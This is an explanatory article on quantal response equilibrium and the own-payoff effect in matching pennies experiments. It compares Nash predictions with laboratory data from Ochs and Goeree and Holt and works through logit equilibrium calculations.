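# Quantal response equilibrium and the effect of a player's own payoffs on choices in experimental games

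## Why does standard theory say that a player's own payoffs should not matter?

Quantal response equilibrium is a model of how people choose in games, which are situations where the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995 as a generalization of Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction of game theory. Economists and political scientists use it to explain the results of laboratory experiments in which people play simple games for money. Many of those results are puzzling because, as Schmutzler (2010) observes in *A unified approach to comparative statics puzzles in experiments*, behaviour often responds to changes that leave the Nash equilibrium the same. In the simplest case, one player's reward for an action goes up, but Nash equilibrium predicts that this player will choose the action exactly as often as before.

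### A game with four outcomes

Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time and without communicating. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. A payoff table lists what each player receives in each of the four possible outcomes, with Row's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

X is a positive number that an experimenter can set. If Row plays Up and Column plays Left, Row receives X and Column receives nothing.

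Row gains only when the choices match (Up with Left, or Down with Right), and Column gains only when they don't. Economists call a two-player game with this structure matching pennies, after a game in which two people each show one side of a coin and one of them keeps both coins if the sides agree. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, give other examples. A goalkeeper wants to dive the way the penalty kick goes, and the kicker wants the opposite. A manager wants to be audited only when the books are in order, while the auditor would rather audit managers who have been careless. The table above is also theirs, taken from an experiment by the economist Jack Ochs, who set X at 1, 4 and 9.

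A player who doesn't know what the other will do can still compare actions by their expected payoffs. An action's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose X is 4 and Row thinks that Column will play Left with probability 0.3. Then Up has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and Down has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Game theorists usually assume that players prefer the action with the higher expected payoff. Osborne (2004), in the textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, points out that this assumption allows for any attitude to risk, because payoffs need not equal sums of money. A player whose payoffs equal the sums of money is risk neutral. For someone who dislikes risk, nine dollars may have a payoff well below nine times that of one dollar.

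The best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the other players are expected to do. In the example it is Up. If Row instead thinks that Column will play Left with probability 0.2, Up and Down both have an expected payoff of 0.8. Row is then indifferent, and Up, Down and any random mixture of the two are all best responses. Osborne shows that for a player with two actions, either one action is strictly better or both actions and all mixtures of them are equally good. So randomizing never gives a player a higher expected payoff than simply choosing a best action.

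### Finding the equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

None of the four cells of the table is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would do better by switching. At Up and Left, Column gets 0 and could get 1 by moving to Right. Once Column plays Right, Row does better with Down. Once Row plays Down, Column does better with Left, and then Row does better with Up, which returns them to the first cell.

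Letting players use mixed strategies solves this problem. A mixed strategy is a random choice with fixed probabilities over the available actions, such as tossing a coin to choose between Up and Down. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can mix. He also showed that in equilibrium a player uses an action only if no other action has a higher expected payoff, which makes mixed equilibria easy to find. A player who mixes between two actions must therefore expect the same payoff from both.

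Let p be the probability that Row plays Up, and q the probability that Column plays Left. Row's side of the calculation is:

- Up has an expected payoff of qX, and Down has an expected payoff of 1 − q.
- These are equal when qX = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/(X + 1).

Column's side is:

- Left has an expected payoff of 1 − p, since it wins only against Down, and Right has an expected payoff of p.
- These are equal when p = 1/2.

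That pair of probabilities is the game's only Nash equilibrium. For the three values of X that Ochs used, it works out as follows:

| X | Probability of Up | Probability of Left | Row's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When Row's payoff for Up and Left grows ninefold, standard theory predicts that Row will still play Up half the time. Only Column's play changes, even though Column's payoffs are the same as before.

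### Why only Column's behaviour moves

X appears only in Row's equation, which is solved for Column's probability. Row's probability comes from Column's equation, which contains only Column's payoffs.

In equilibrium, Row still plays Up 50% of the time when X rises to 9. Suppose the larger payoff led Row to play Up 60% of the time instead. Column would then win 60% of the time with Right and 40% of the time with Left, so Column's best response would be to play Right always. But Up earns Row nothing against Right, so Row should switch to Down. Playing Up 40% of the time fails too, since Column would always play Left and Row would want to play Up every time. Row is willing to mix only if Column also mixes, and Column is willing to mix only if Row plays Up 50% of the time.

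Column, meanwhile, plays Left less often as X rises, so that Up remains no better than Down for Row. Row collects the prize in one round out of four when X is 1 (0.5 × 0.5), but in only one out of twenty when X is 9 (0.5 × 0.1). Row still earns more when X is 9, as the last column of the table shows, without playing any differently.

Goeree and colleagues draw this in a diagram similar to supply and demand, with the probability of Right on the horizontal axis and the probability of Up on the vertical axis. Column's best response is a flat line at a height of one half. Row's best response is a step that drops from always Up to always Down at the point where Row is indifferent. Raising X moves the step to the right, so the probability of Right where the lines cross rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9, while the probability of Up stays at one half.

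This runs against the ordinary idea that people do more of something when the reward for it rises. The political scientist George Tsebelis thought that whole fields had gone wrong by relying on that idea. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), he contrasted someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with a driver deciding whether to speed. Police, unlike rain, respond to what people do, so the driver is in a game with them. In that game's mixed equilibrium, a larger penalty changes how often the police enforce the law but not how often drivers speed. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a strategic opponent like the weather, and he found examples in regulation and international economic sanctions.

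It is not obvious, though, why Row would play Up exactly half the time. Rasmusen (1996), in *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies*, gives a tennis example in which one of the receiver's payoffs changes to 90 but the receiver's mix stays the same. He explains this "well-known peculiarity" by saying that the receiver picks a mix that gives the server no incentive to make the same choice every time. Osborne warns against this reading, because the theory doesn't suppose that players choose their probabilities to keep the opponent indifferent. His version, which is easier to defend, is that Up and Down are worth the same to Row in equilibrium, so Row would do equally well with any other mix, but one half is the only frequency at which neither player has a reason to change.

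Osborne also gives an interpretation of the equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Members of a large population who play Row are randomly paired with members of another who play Column. Half of the Row population always plays Up and half always plays Down, so each Column player faces the same odds as if every opponent were tossing a coin. The equilibrium then describes the share of each population that plays each action, which makes it easier to test on a group of people. This interpretation doesn't explain how the population would arrive at those shares, which Osborne treats as a separate problem.

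### How far the result extends

The invariance holds for every positive X in this game, but it doesn't hold in every game. If X were negative, Down would be better for Row whatever Column did, and Row would never play Up. The argument works only if the mixed equilibrium still exists after the payoffs change. In *Crime and Punishment*, a reply to Tsebelis, Weissing and Ostrom (1991) argued that his claim holds in some games with mixed equilibria and fails in others, depending on how a player is linked to the other players, including any in a similar position. In a game with two players, two actions each and a single equilibrium in which both mix, each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs.

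It also matters that the table changes only Row's payoff. In a zero-sum game, one player wins whatever the other loses, so raising one of Row's payoffs lowers one of Column's. *Comparative statics of mixed-strategy equilibria in noncooperative two-person games* (1984) generalizes an observation that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made about such games. When both players have two actions and the equilibrium is fully mixed, raising one of the entries makes each player use the associated action less. In a zero-sum version of the table above, Row would play Up with probability 1/(X + 1), which is 0.2 when X is 4. Raising X would make Row play Up less often, because Column would have more to lose.

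Ochs's table avoids this by holding Column's payoffs fixed, so that X affects only Row's incentives. If Row players choose Up more often when X rises, that is an own-payoff effect, which means that a player chooses an action more often after one of their own payoffs from it increases, even though Nash equilibrium predicts no change.

### Coordination games

In matching pennies, the players want opposite things and there is one equilibrium. A coordination game has several Nash equilibria, and the players do well by settling on the same one, though they may disagree about which. In one of Osborne's examples, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different concerts. Both going to either concert is an equilibrium, and there is also a mixed equilibrium.

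In other coordination games everyone agrees on the best outcome and may still miss it. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe a joint project in which each of two people chooses low effort (one unit) or high effort (two units). The result depends on whichever effort is smaller, so extra work by one person alone is wasted. Each unit of the smaller effort is worth V to both of them, and each unit of a player's own effort costs that player C, with C positive and less than V:

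| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2V − 2C, 2V − 2C | V − 2C, V − C |
| Low | V − C, V − 2C | V − C, V − C |

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose high effort, since a player who switched to low effort would save C but lose V. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose low effort, since the extra unit of effort would cost a player C and add nothing. The low-effort equilibrium pays each player half as much as the high-effort one.

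Neither argument depends on the size of C, as long as it stays between zero and V. The game has the same two pure-strategy equilibria whether effort costs 5% of what it is worth or 95%. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, make the same point for a game with any number of players and a range of effort levels. Any common level of effort is an equilibrium in that game, even though one would reasonably expect people to work harder when effort costs little and the group is small.

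There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the cost does matter. If p now stands for the probability that the other player chooses high effort, then high effort has an expected payoff of V − 2C + pV, and low effort has a certain payoff of V − C. The difference is pV − C, so a player is indifferent when p = C/V. If V is 1, tripling C from 0.25 to 0.75 also triples the equilibrium probability of high effort, from 0.25 to 0.75.

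The cause is the same indifference condition that fixed Row's behaviour in matching pennies. When effort costs more, it is worth making only if the other player is more likely to make it too, so the probability of effort that keeps both players indifferent must rise. If only Row's cost rose, Column's probability of effort would rise and Row's would not change. Goeree and Holt note that the perverse effect also occurs in the game with many effort levels, in equilibria where players randomize between two of them.

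C/V makes more sense as a threshold than as a frequency. A player should choose high effort only if they think the other player will do so with a probability above C/V. A higher cost should therefore discourage effort, as one would expect, because a player needs more confidence in the other to justify the risk. But in the mixed equilibrium, C/V is the predicted frequency of high effort, which means effort should rise with its cost.

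An experimenter can easily test whether people ignore a ninefold increase in their own prize by raising X and counting how often the Row players go Up. To test whether the cost of effort also fails to affect people's choices, the experimenter can raise C and count how many still choose high effort.

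## What do people do when their own payoff is raised in matching pennies?

Ochs (1995), in *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*, had people play the game in which Row earns X for Up and Left, with X set to 1, 9 or 4. Sixteen people played each version. According to Goeree and colleagues, each person stayed in the role of Row or Column throughout and faced a randomly drawn opponent in every round, for 56 to 64 rounds.

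Random rematching keeps each round close to a single play of the game, between people who already have some experience of how the other side behaves. Two people who play matching pennies against each other fifty times can look for habits in each other's choices and exploit them, which turns the fifty rounds into one long, complicated game. There is much less to gain from that when the opponent keeps changing.

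Ochs also made it easy for subjects to mix their actions. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) points out that they declared how many of the next ten plays would go to each action. Someone who wanted to play Up 70% of the time could say seven.

He paid them in points that worked as lottery tickets for a cash prize, to keep their attitudes to risk from affecting their choices. A player either wins the prize or doesn't, so in the standard theory of choice under risk, a 9% chance of winning is worth nine times a 1% chance, whatever the player's attitude to risk. Goeree and colleagues call the evidence that this procedure works in practice "at best mixed".

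A point didn't have the same value for both roles. Turocy's *Doing statistical game theory* (2016) uses a conversion into 1982 US cents in which a point in the X = 4 game was worth about 0.28 cents to Row and 1.11 cents to Column. Row's four-point prize was therefore worth the same as Column's one-point prize. X sets the ratio of Row's prize for Up to Row's prize for Down, and the Nash prediction depends only on that ratio.

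### The frequencies in repeated play

When X was 1, both roles split about evenly, as Nash equilibrium predicts. For X = 4, Turocy gives the frequencies by block of rounds, up to round 52:

| Rounds | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% |
| Average over all 52 | 56.1% | 34.8% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |

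*Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* estimates that Row plays Up about 63% of the time in the most lopsided version, where X is 9. Row's frequency of Up therefore rises from roughly 50% to 56% to 63% as the prize for it grows, while Nash equilibrium predicts 50% in every version.

Inexperience doesn't explain this well. Row players chose Up more often in rounds 33 to 48 than they had at the start, so they moved further from the Nash frequency as they gained experience. The drop to 45.5% at the end is in the opposite direction, but it comes from only eight Row players over four rounds, so I would give it little weight.

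Column players responded to X in the direction Nash equilibrium predicts, but only about half as much. Their choice of Left fell from about 50% to 35%, when it should have fallen to 20%. For Row, the theory predicts no change, but Row's choices did change. Either departure from the theory could occur without the other, though people often conflate them.

In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues discuss a game with the same strategic structure as Ochs's game with X at 9, and both departures appear there too. Under random matching, Row chose the high-prize action significantly more than half the time, and Column chose Right significantly less often than the 90% that Nash equilibrium requires. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber also found both departures in similar games at Caltech.

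In the X = 4 game, Column players chose Left 34.8% of the time, so Up earned Row players 1.39 points on average (0.348 × 4) and Down earned 0.65. A Row player who cared only about points should have chosen Up every time. Row players therefore chose Up more often than Nash equilibrium predicts, but much less often than would have maximized their points. The choice mattered less for Column players, since Right won 56% of the time and Left 44%. They chose Right 65% of the time.

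### The same game played once

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, took games in which people behave as Nash equilibrium predicts and changed a payoff so that they no longer did. One of the ten games was matching pennies. Fifty people, half of them in each role, played it once, for payoffs in cents:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
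| Up | X, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Down | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

As before, Column is indifferent when Row plays Up half the time. Row is indifferent when qX + 40(1 − q) = 40q + 80(1 − q), where q is the probability of Left, and this gives q = 40/X. Goeree and Holt set X at 80, which makes the game symmetric, then at 320 and at 44:

| X | Up, observed | Up, Nash | Left, observed | Left, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
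| 44 | 8% | 50% | 80% | 91% |
| 80 | 48% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 320 | 96% | 50% | 16% | 12.5% |

In the symmetric game, the prediction was about as accurate as it could be with 25 people in each role. The own-payoff effect was nearly as large as possible, since 24 of the 25 Row players chose Up when X was 320 and only two did when X was 44.

Column players had the same payoffs in all three games and no earlier rounds to learn from. If they had expected Row to go Up half the time, Left and Right would both have been worth 60 cents, giving them no reason to prefer either. Yet 21 of the 25 went Right when X was 320, and 20 of the 25 went Left when X was 44. Those actions win if Row chooses the action with the larger possible payoff. This suggests that Column players looked at Row's payoffs, guessed what Row would do and chose accordingly.

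If that is right, Column players leaned to Right because they expected Up, and their frequencies came close to the Nash values for a reason that Nash equilibrium rules out. In equilibrium, Column also leans to Right but is indifferent between the two actions. These players were correct to prefer Right, which was worth 78.4 cents against the actual Row players, while Left was worth 41.6. *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2019) provides more direct evidence, from games of this kind in which players were asked to state their beliefs. When X was large, Column players overwhelmingly expected Up and overestimated how often Row players chose it.

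With X at 320, four of the 25 Column players went Left, which made Up worth an average of 84.8 cents to Row and Down 73.6. If just one of those four had gone Right instead, Down would have been the better choice, and the 24 Row players who chose Up would have been wrong. Because they played the game only once, they had no way to learn which choice was better.

Column clearly moves too little in repeated play, but the one-shot games give much weaker evidence of this. In the 320 game, the gap between 16% and 12.5% amounts to less than one person, and in the 44 game the gap is fewer than three people.

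### Why the effect is so much larger in one-shot play

Subtracting 40 from every payoff in Goeree and Holt's table and dividing by 40 gives Ochs's table, with a prize X for Up and Left of (320 − 40)/40 = 7. The 320 game therefore falls between Ochs's games with X = 4 and X = 9. People who played the 320 game once chose Up 96% of the time, compared with 56% and about 63% in those two games, which people played repeatedly.

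Some of this difference may come from how the experiments recorded choices. A person who mildly favours Up can assign it to six plays out of ten in Ochs's design, but in a single play will probably choose Up. If everyone is like that, 96% of people could choose Up in a single play even though none of them would choose it in 96% of repeated plays. This can't explain all of the difference, because the Caltech subjects chose one action per round and still chose Up only around 60% of the time.

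Feedback is the more obvious possible explanation. A Row player who goes Up in every round keeps meeting Column players who have learned to go Right, and earns nothing in those rounds. That experience, which someone playing only once doesn't get, gives Row a reason to try Down.

The direction of the own-payoff effect is a common finding, but its size varies and also seems to depend on the details of the setting. Friedman and Zhao (2021), in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, varied how they matched players, whether play was continuous or in discrete rounds, and whether players could state a mixture. Nash equilibrium predicted behaviour relatively well when each player faced the average choice of the whole other group instead of one random opponent. When students in Beijing played Goeree and Holt's asymmetric games for 50 rounds, Row players showed almost no own-payoff effect where the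 asymmetry was large.

A defender of Nash equilibrium can argue that the one-shot results reflect inexperience, and that the theory describes where play settles once people know what to expect. Inexperience doesn't explain Ochs's results, because his Row players still favoured Up after more than thirty rounds. But repeated play can't show whether Column players foresee Row's response or learn about it from losing. The one-shot games suggest that they foresee it, since players there have had no chance to learn.

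### Simple explanations that don't fit

Neither role split evenly between its two options at every value of X, as both would have if everyone had made little effort and just tossed a coin.

In a better version, people play the Nash equilibrium most of the time and sometimes choose at random. Let e be the share of choices made with a coin toss. With X at 4, Column then plays Left with frequency 0.2(1 − e) + 0.5e, which matches the observed 34.8% if e is about one half, a large share. Row plays Up with frequency 0.5(1 − e) + 0.5e, which is one half whatever e is, because random choices pull frequencies towards 50% and Row's Nash frequency is already 50%.

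Risk aversion alone, however strong, can't change Row's equilibrium choices either. Suppose paying in lottery tickets failed to make players risk neutral, and Row valued a prize at the square root of its points. A prize of four points would then count as two, and Row would be indifferent when Column went Left one third of the time, which is very near what Column players did. But Goeree and colleagues point out that Column is still indifferent only when Row plays Up with probability one half. Column can win only one point or nothing, so with no intermediate prize, Column's attitude to risk has no effect.

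Assuming a different kind of caution, maximin play, makes the predictions worse. A maximin player picks the mixture with the highest guaranteed expected payoff. For Row, this means playing Up with probability 1/(X + 1), which falls as the prize for Up rises. Friedman and Zhao found that Nash equilibrium predicted better than maximin in all their treatments.

Row players might instead ignore the opponent and choose the action with the biggest prize. This nearly describes the one-shot Row players, but in Ochs's game it would mean choosing Up every time. It also doesn't explain Column's choices, because Column's two winning payoffs are equal.

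For Ochs's game with X at 4, the candidates compare as follows:

| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 56% | 35% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |
| Coin tossing by everyone | 50% | 50% |
| Nash equilibrium, with half of all choices random | 50% | 35% |
| Nash equilibrium, with square-root values for Row | 50% | 33% |
| Maximin | 20% | 50% |
| Going for the biggest prize | 100% | 50% |

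Two of these explanations predict Column's choices very closely but still predict that Row chooses each action exactly half the time. The version with random errors does so because it assumes that a player is as likely to make a mistake that costs a lot as one that costs nothing. In the experiment, however, Row players chose the better action more often than the worse one, though they still chose the worse one often.

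## How does quantal response equilibrium work, and why does it make choices follow own payoffs?

To model Ochs's Row players, we need a rule that relates how often a person picks the worse of two actions to how much worse it is. Psychologists proposed such rules decades before game theorists used them.

### Judging two lights

*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) begins with experiments in which subjects say which of two lights is brighter. They rarely make mistakes when one light is much brighter, but as the difference approaches zero, they become almost equally likely to choose either one.

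The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people compare noisy impressions. In his account, when a subject judges which of two lights is brighter, the perceived brightness of each is its true brightness plus a random error. The subject always names the light that seems brighter, and is wrong only when the errors reverse the true order. Mistakes are less likely when the true difference is big, because only large errors can reverse it, and those are rare.

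In 1959, R. Duncan Luce modeled choice frequencies directly. In his simplest rule, the probability of choosing an option is its intensity divided by the sum of the intensities of all the options. Economists can apply this rule by replacing intensity with expected payoff. A person choosing between an action worth 3 and an action worth 1 would take the better one 75% of the time.

The 2018 primer by Goeree and colleagues points out two drawbacks. The ratio makes no sense if payoffs can be negative, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes the answer. If both actions above were worth 10 more, the better one would get only 13/24 of the choices, or 54%, although nothing of strategic importance has changed. It would also help to have a parameter for the amount of noise. Replacing each payoff by an exponential solves all of this:

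probability of action j = exp(λu_j) / [exp(λu_1) + exp(λu_2) + ...]

Here u_j is the expected payoff of action j, and λ (lambda) is a number called the precision, which is zero or more. This is the logit formula. Some papers use the error parameter μ, which is 1/λ. With only two actions, the formula depends only on how much more the first is worth than the second. If that difference is d, then

probability of the first action = S(λd), where S(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

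S is a smooth curve shaped like a stretched letter S. It passes through one half at zero and climbs towards one. At a precision of 1 it gives these frequencies:

| Advantage of the better action | How often a player chooses it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

A mistake that lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 is nearly as common as the right choice, while one that lowers it by 4 happens about one time in fifty. The version of Nash equilibrium with random coin tosses does not make larger mistakes rarer.

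A quantal response function is a smooth rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen and raises that chance as the action's expected payoff rises. The logit formula is the most common example, but there are many others.

### Where the exponentials come from

The exponentials in the logit formula can be derived in at least two ways. Goeree and colleagues mention the one that goes back to Luce. The formula follows if adding a constant to all payoffs never changes the choice probabilities, and if the ratio between the probabilities of two actions never depends on the payoff of a third.

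The other derivation goes back to Thurstone's idea. A player adds a random shock to the expected payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest total, u_j + ε_j/λ. The shocks ε_j are independent and have the same distribution. Normally distributed shocks give the probit model, which has no simple formula. The logit formula comes from the extreme-value distribution, in which a shock is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

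The calculation is short:

- Multiplying every total by λ doesn't change which is highest, so the player picks the action with the highest λu_j + ε_j.
- The same action has the lowest value of T_j = exp(−λu_j) × exp(−ε_j), because T_j falls when the total rises.
- With this distribution, exp(−ε_j) is greater than t with probability exp(−t). That makes it a waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant rate of one per minute.
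- Multiplying it by exp(−λu_j) shortens or lengthens the wait, so that T_j is the waiting time for an event with a rate of exp(λu_j) per minute.
- When several independent events each have a constant rate, the probability that a particular one happens first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

The last line is the logit formula. It is as if each action had an alarm clock and the player chose the action whose clock rang first, where the clocks for better actions tend to ring sooner.

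The assumption that all shocks have the same distribution matters because, if one action's shocks were much more variable than another's, players could choose it often even though its expected payoff was low. In an example from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's 2005 paper, three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The shocks to the first have a variance of 10, and the shocks to the other two have almost no variance. Players choose the first action about half the time and the second almost never.

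### Precision and its units

At a precision of zero, every exponential equals one, so the player chooses all actions equally often, whatever their payoffs. As precision grows, the ratio between the probabilities of a better and a worse action, exp(λd), grows without limit, and the player's choices approach a best response.

The exponent λu_j must have no units, so if payoffs are in dollars, precision is measured per dollar. A precision of 2 per dollar is the same as 0.02 for each cent. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, describe precision as being in units of inverse utility. One of Ochs's points corresponds to 40 cents in Goeree and Holt's one-shot game, so a precision of 1 per point is the same as 0.025 for each cent in that game.

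So an estimate of 5 in one experiment and 0.05 in another may describe equally careful players. The choice of units also matters within a single experiment if the two roles earn at different rates. In Ochs's game with X at 4, a point was worth about four times as much money to Column as to Row, so giving both roles the same precision per point is a different model from giving both the same precision per unit of money.

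Higher stakes should also make play more precise. In the logit formula, multiplying every payoff by ten while holding the precision parameter λ fixed has the same effect on choices as multiplying λ by ten. This isn't always realistic. Goeree and colleagues point out that a shock of 25 cents is unlikely when someone is deciding about pennies but would be ordinary in a decision about hundreds of dollars. They suggest multiplying payoffs by shocks instead of adding shocks to them. The resulting rule raises each expected payoff to the power λ and then takes Luce's ratio, so only the ratios between payoffs matter. They report that this version fits better in experiments where the stakes range from a few dollars to several hundred. The logit version is easier to trust when the games being compared have similar stakes.

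### Players who expect each other's noise

In a game, the expected payoff of an action depends on what the other player does, and the other player's choices are noisy too.

A small example from the 2018 primer shows how to deal with this. Two people each choose between two locations. The first is worth V minus the probability p that the other person goes there, because of congestion, and the second is always worth 0.5. Both people use Luce's ratio, so each chooses the first location with probability (V − p)/(V − p + 0.5). The formula therefore takes one probability as its input and gives another as its output. If V is 1 and people expect p to be 0.9, they go to the first location only 17% of the time, so the expectation is badly wrong. If they expect 0.5, they go there half the time, as expected. If V is 5/3, an expectation of 2/3 produces a probability of 2/3.

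*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a fixed point in the players' choice probabilities, with one probability for each action of each player. If each player works out expected payoffs from the other players' probabilities and responds with a quantal response function, the result is the same set of probabilities. When the response function is the logit formula, the equilibrium is called a logit QRE. Replacing quantal responses with best responses gives the definition of Nash equilibrium.

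Players in a QRE have beliefs that are correct on average, but they don't always choose the best response to them. They also account for each other's errors, unlike players in a Nash equilibrium with noise added afterwards.

The primer has an example of how much this can matter. Two sellers choose prices between 60 and 160. The cheaper one sells one unit, while the other must match the lower price and sells only a fraction of a unit. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 60, whatever the fraction is. In an experiment by Monica Capra and colleagues, the average price was just under 70 when the fraction was 0.2 but 121 when it was 0.8. Noise alone can't explain an average of 121, because prices chosen at random would average 110. But if a rival sometimes charges too much, and being undercut isn't very costly, it pays to charge more as well,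 which gives the rival a reason to do the same. The logit QRE predicts averages of 78 and 128, using a precision estimated from a different experiment.

### Existence and the link to Nash equilibrium

Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one QRE. In a game with two players and two actions each, a pair of probabilities (p, q) is a point in a square. Computing expected payoffs from that pair and applying the response functions gives another point in the same square, and a small change in the first point causes only a small change in the second. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a square to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is a QRE. The theorem also covers the higher-dimensional shapes that arise with more players and actions.

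McKelvey and Palfrey proved that if the precision λ grows without limit along a sequence of logit equilibria, and the choice probabilities converge, then their limit is a Nash equilibrium. If it weren't, some player would still use an action with positive probability in the limit even though another action had an expected payoff higher by some amount d. Far enough along the sequence, the difference would be at least d/2, so the probability of the worse action would be at most exp(−λd/2) times that of the better one. That bound shrinks to zero as λ grows, which contradicts the assumption that the worse action keeps a positive probability in the limit.

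Some Nash equilibria aren't limits of any such series. In games with several Nash equilibria, McKelvey and Palfrey selected one by following the path of logit equilibria that starts from random play at zero precision. Matching pennies has only one Nash equilibrium, so the path leads there.

### Mistakes or hidden tastes

The shocks may be mistakes, as with the lights, where the player misjudges what an action is worth. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* also allows them to be real differences in what people want, such as envy, altruism or dislike of risk, which the researcher can't observe, and in that case the player isn't making a mistake. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) lists similar possibilities, including variation between people, changes in one person's preferences, and reactions to information that the researcher doesn't have.

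The second interpretation comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1973 tried to explain why anyone would play a mixed strategy. He added a small random amount to each player's payoffs and let only that player see it. Each player then almost always has a single best action and takes it, but the choice looks random to an opponent who can't see the random amounts. Harsanyi studied what happens as these amounts shrink towards zero, which leads back to Nash equilibrium. In a QRE they stay large enough to affect behaviour. *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996) shows that a QRE is also an equilibrium of a game in which random amounts are added to players' payoffs and known only privately.

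Both interpretations predict the same choice frequencies, so average choices in a single game can't distinguish between them. They differ on how practice should affect behaviour. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) treats quantal response as a shortcut for modelling people with limited experience, whose judgements of what works best are still inaccurate. On that view, precision should usually rise as people play more, and behaviour should approach Nash equilibrium. If the shocks are tastes, there is no reason for them to fade. A person with a lasting taste should also choose more consistently from one round to the next than a person who makes independent mistakes.

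The logit formula can also be derived without shocks. Entropy measures how random a set of probabilities is. It equals minus the sum of p_j × ln(p_j) and is highest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose a player values both expected payoff and randomness, and maximizes expected payoff plus 1/λ times entropy. At the best mixture, u_j − (ln(p_j) + 1)/λ must be the same for every action, since otherwise the player would gain by shifting some probability from one action to another. Solving for p_j gives the logit formula.

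Bland and Turocy show that, with the expected payoffs held fixed, logit choices are the most random choices that still earn a given total, and λ is the rate at which randomness trades off against payoff. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) extends the link with this kind of maximization to a much broader class of shocks. The derivation explains why the same formula appears in statistics and physics, although it seems unlikely that people in an experiment literally enjoy randomness. A researcher who knows only how much players earn, and assumes nothing else about them, would arrive at the same formula.

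### Solving the game with prize X

Let p again be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. In Ochs's game, the advantage of Up over Down is (X + 1)q − 1, and the advantage of Left over Right is 1 − 2p. A logit QRE therefore solves two equations:

- p = S(λ((X + 1)q − 1))
- q = S(λ(1 − 2p))

When X is 1, the solution is p = q = 1/2 at any precision, because both advantages are then zero. For other values there is no neat formula, but one can find the answer by going back and forth between the equations. Set λ to 1 and X to 4, and suppose at first that Column plays Left half the time. Then Up is worth 2 and Down is worth 0.5, so Row plays Up with probability S(1.5), which is 0.818. Against that, Column plays Left with probability S(−0.635), which is 0.346. This makes Up less attractive, and Row's probability drops to 0.675. The numbers continue as follows:

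| Step | Left, as Row expects it | Up, Row's response | Left, Column's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.346 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.675 | 0.413 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 0.744 | 0.380 |
| 4 | 0.380 | 0.711 | 0.396 |
| 5 | 0.396 | 0.727 | 0.388 |
| 6 | 0.388 | 0.720 | 0.392 |
| Limit | 0.391 | 0.722 | 0.391 |

Each step overshoots by about half as much as the one before, and the values converge to p = 0.722 and q = 0.391. At those values, Row's expected payoff is 1.56 from Up and 0.61 from Down. Row therefore favours Up but still plays Down 28% of the time, even though Down's expected payoff is 0.95 lower.

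The same calculation for all three of Ochs's games, at a precision of 1, gives:

| X | Up, logit QRE | Up, Nash | Left, logit QRE | Left, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 72% | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| 9 | 89% | 50% | 31% | 10% |

In this example, the model uses one parameter to produce both of the departures from Nash equilibrium found in Ochs's data, but it doesn't match their sizes. Ochs's Row players chose Up about 56% of the time when X was 4, well below the 72% in the example.

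The back-and-forth method finds the solution but doesn't describe how people reach it. It also fails at higher precision. With X still at 4 and precision at 2, Row's probability keeps jumping between 0.99 and 0.32, although the game has an equilibrium at 0.72. Bland and Turocy note that this method works when precision is low enough but may not converge otherwise. A safer method is to try every value of p from 0 to 1 in small steps, compute q from the second equation, put q into the first, and look for the value of p that comes back unchanged.

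This game has exactly one such value. A higher p makes Column play Left less often, which in turn makes Row play Up less often. The output p therefore falls as the input p rises. The output is above the input when the input is 0 and below it when the input is 1, so the two are equal exactly once.

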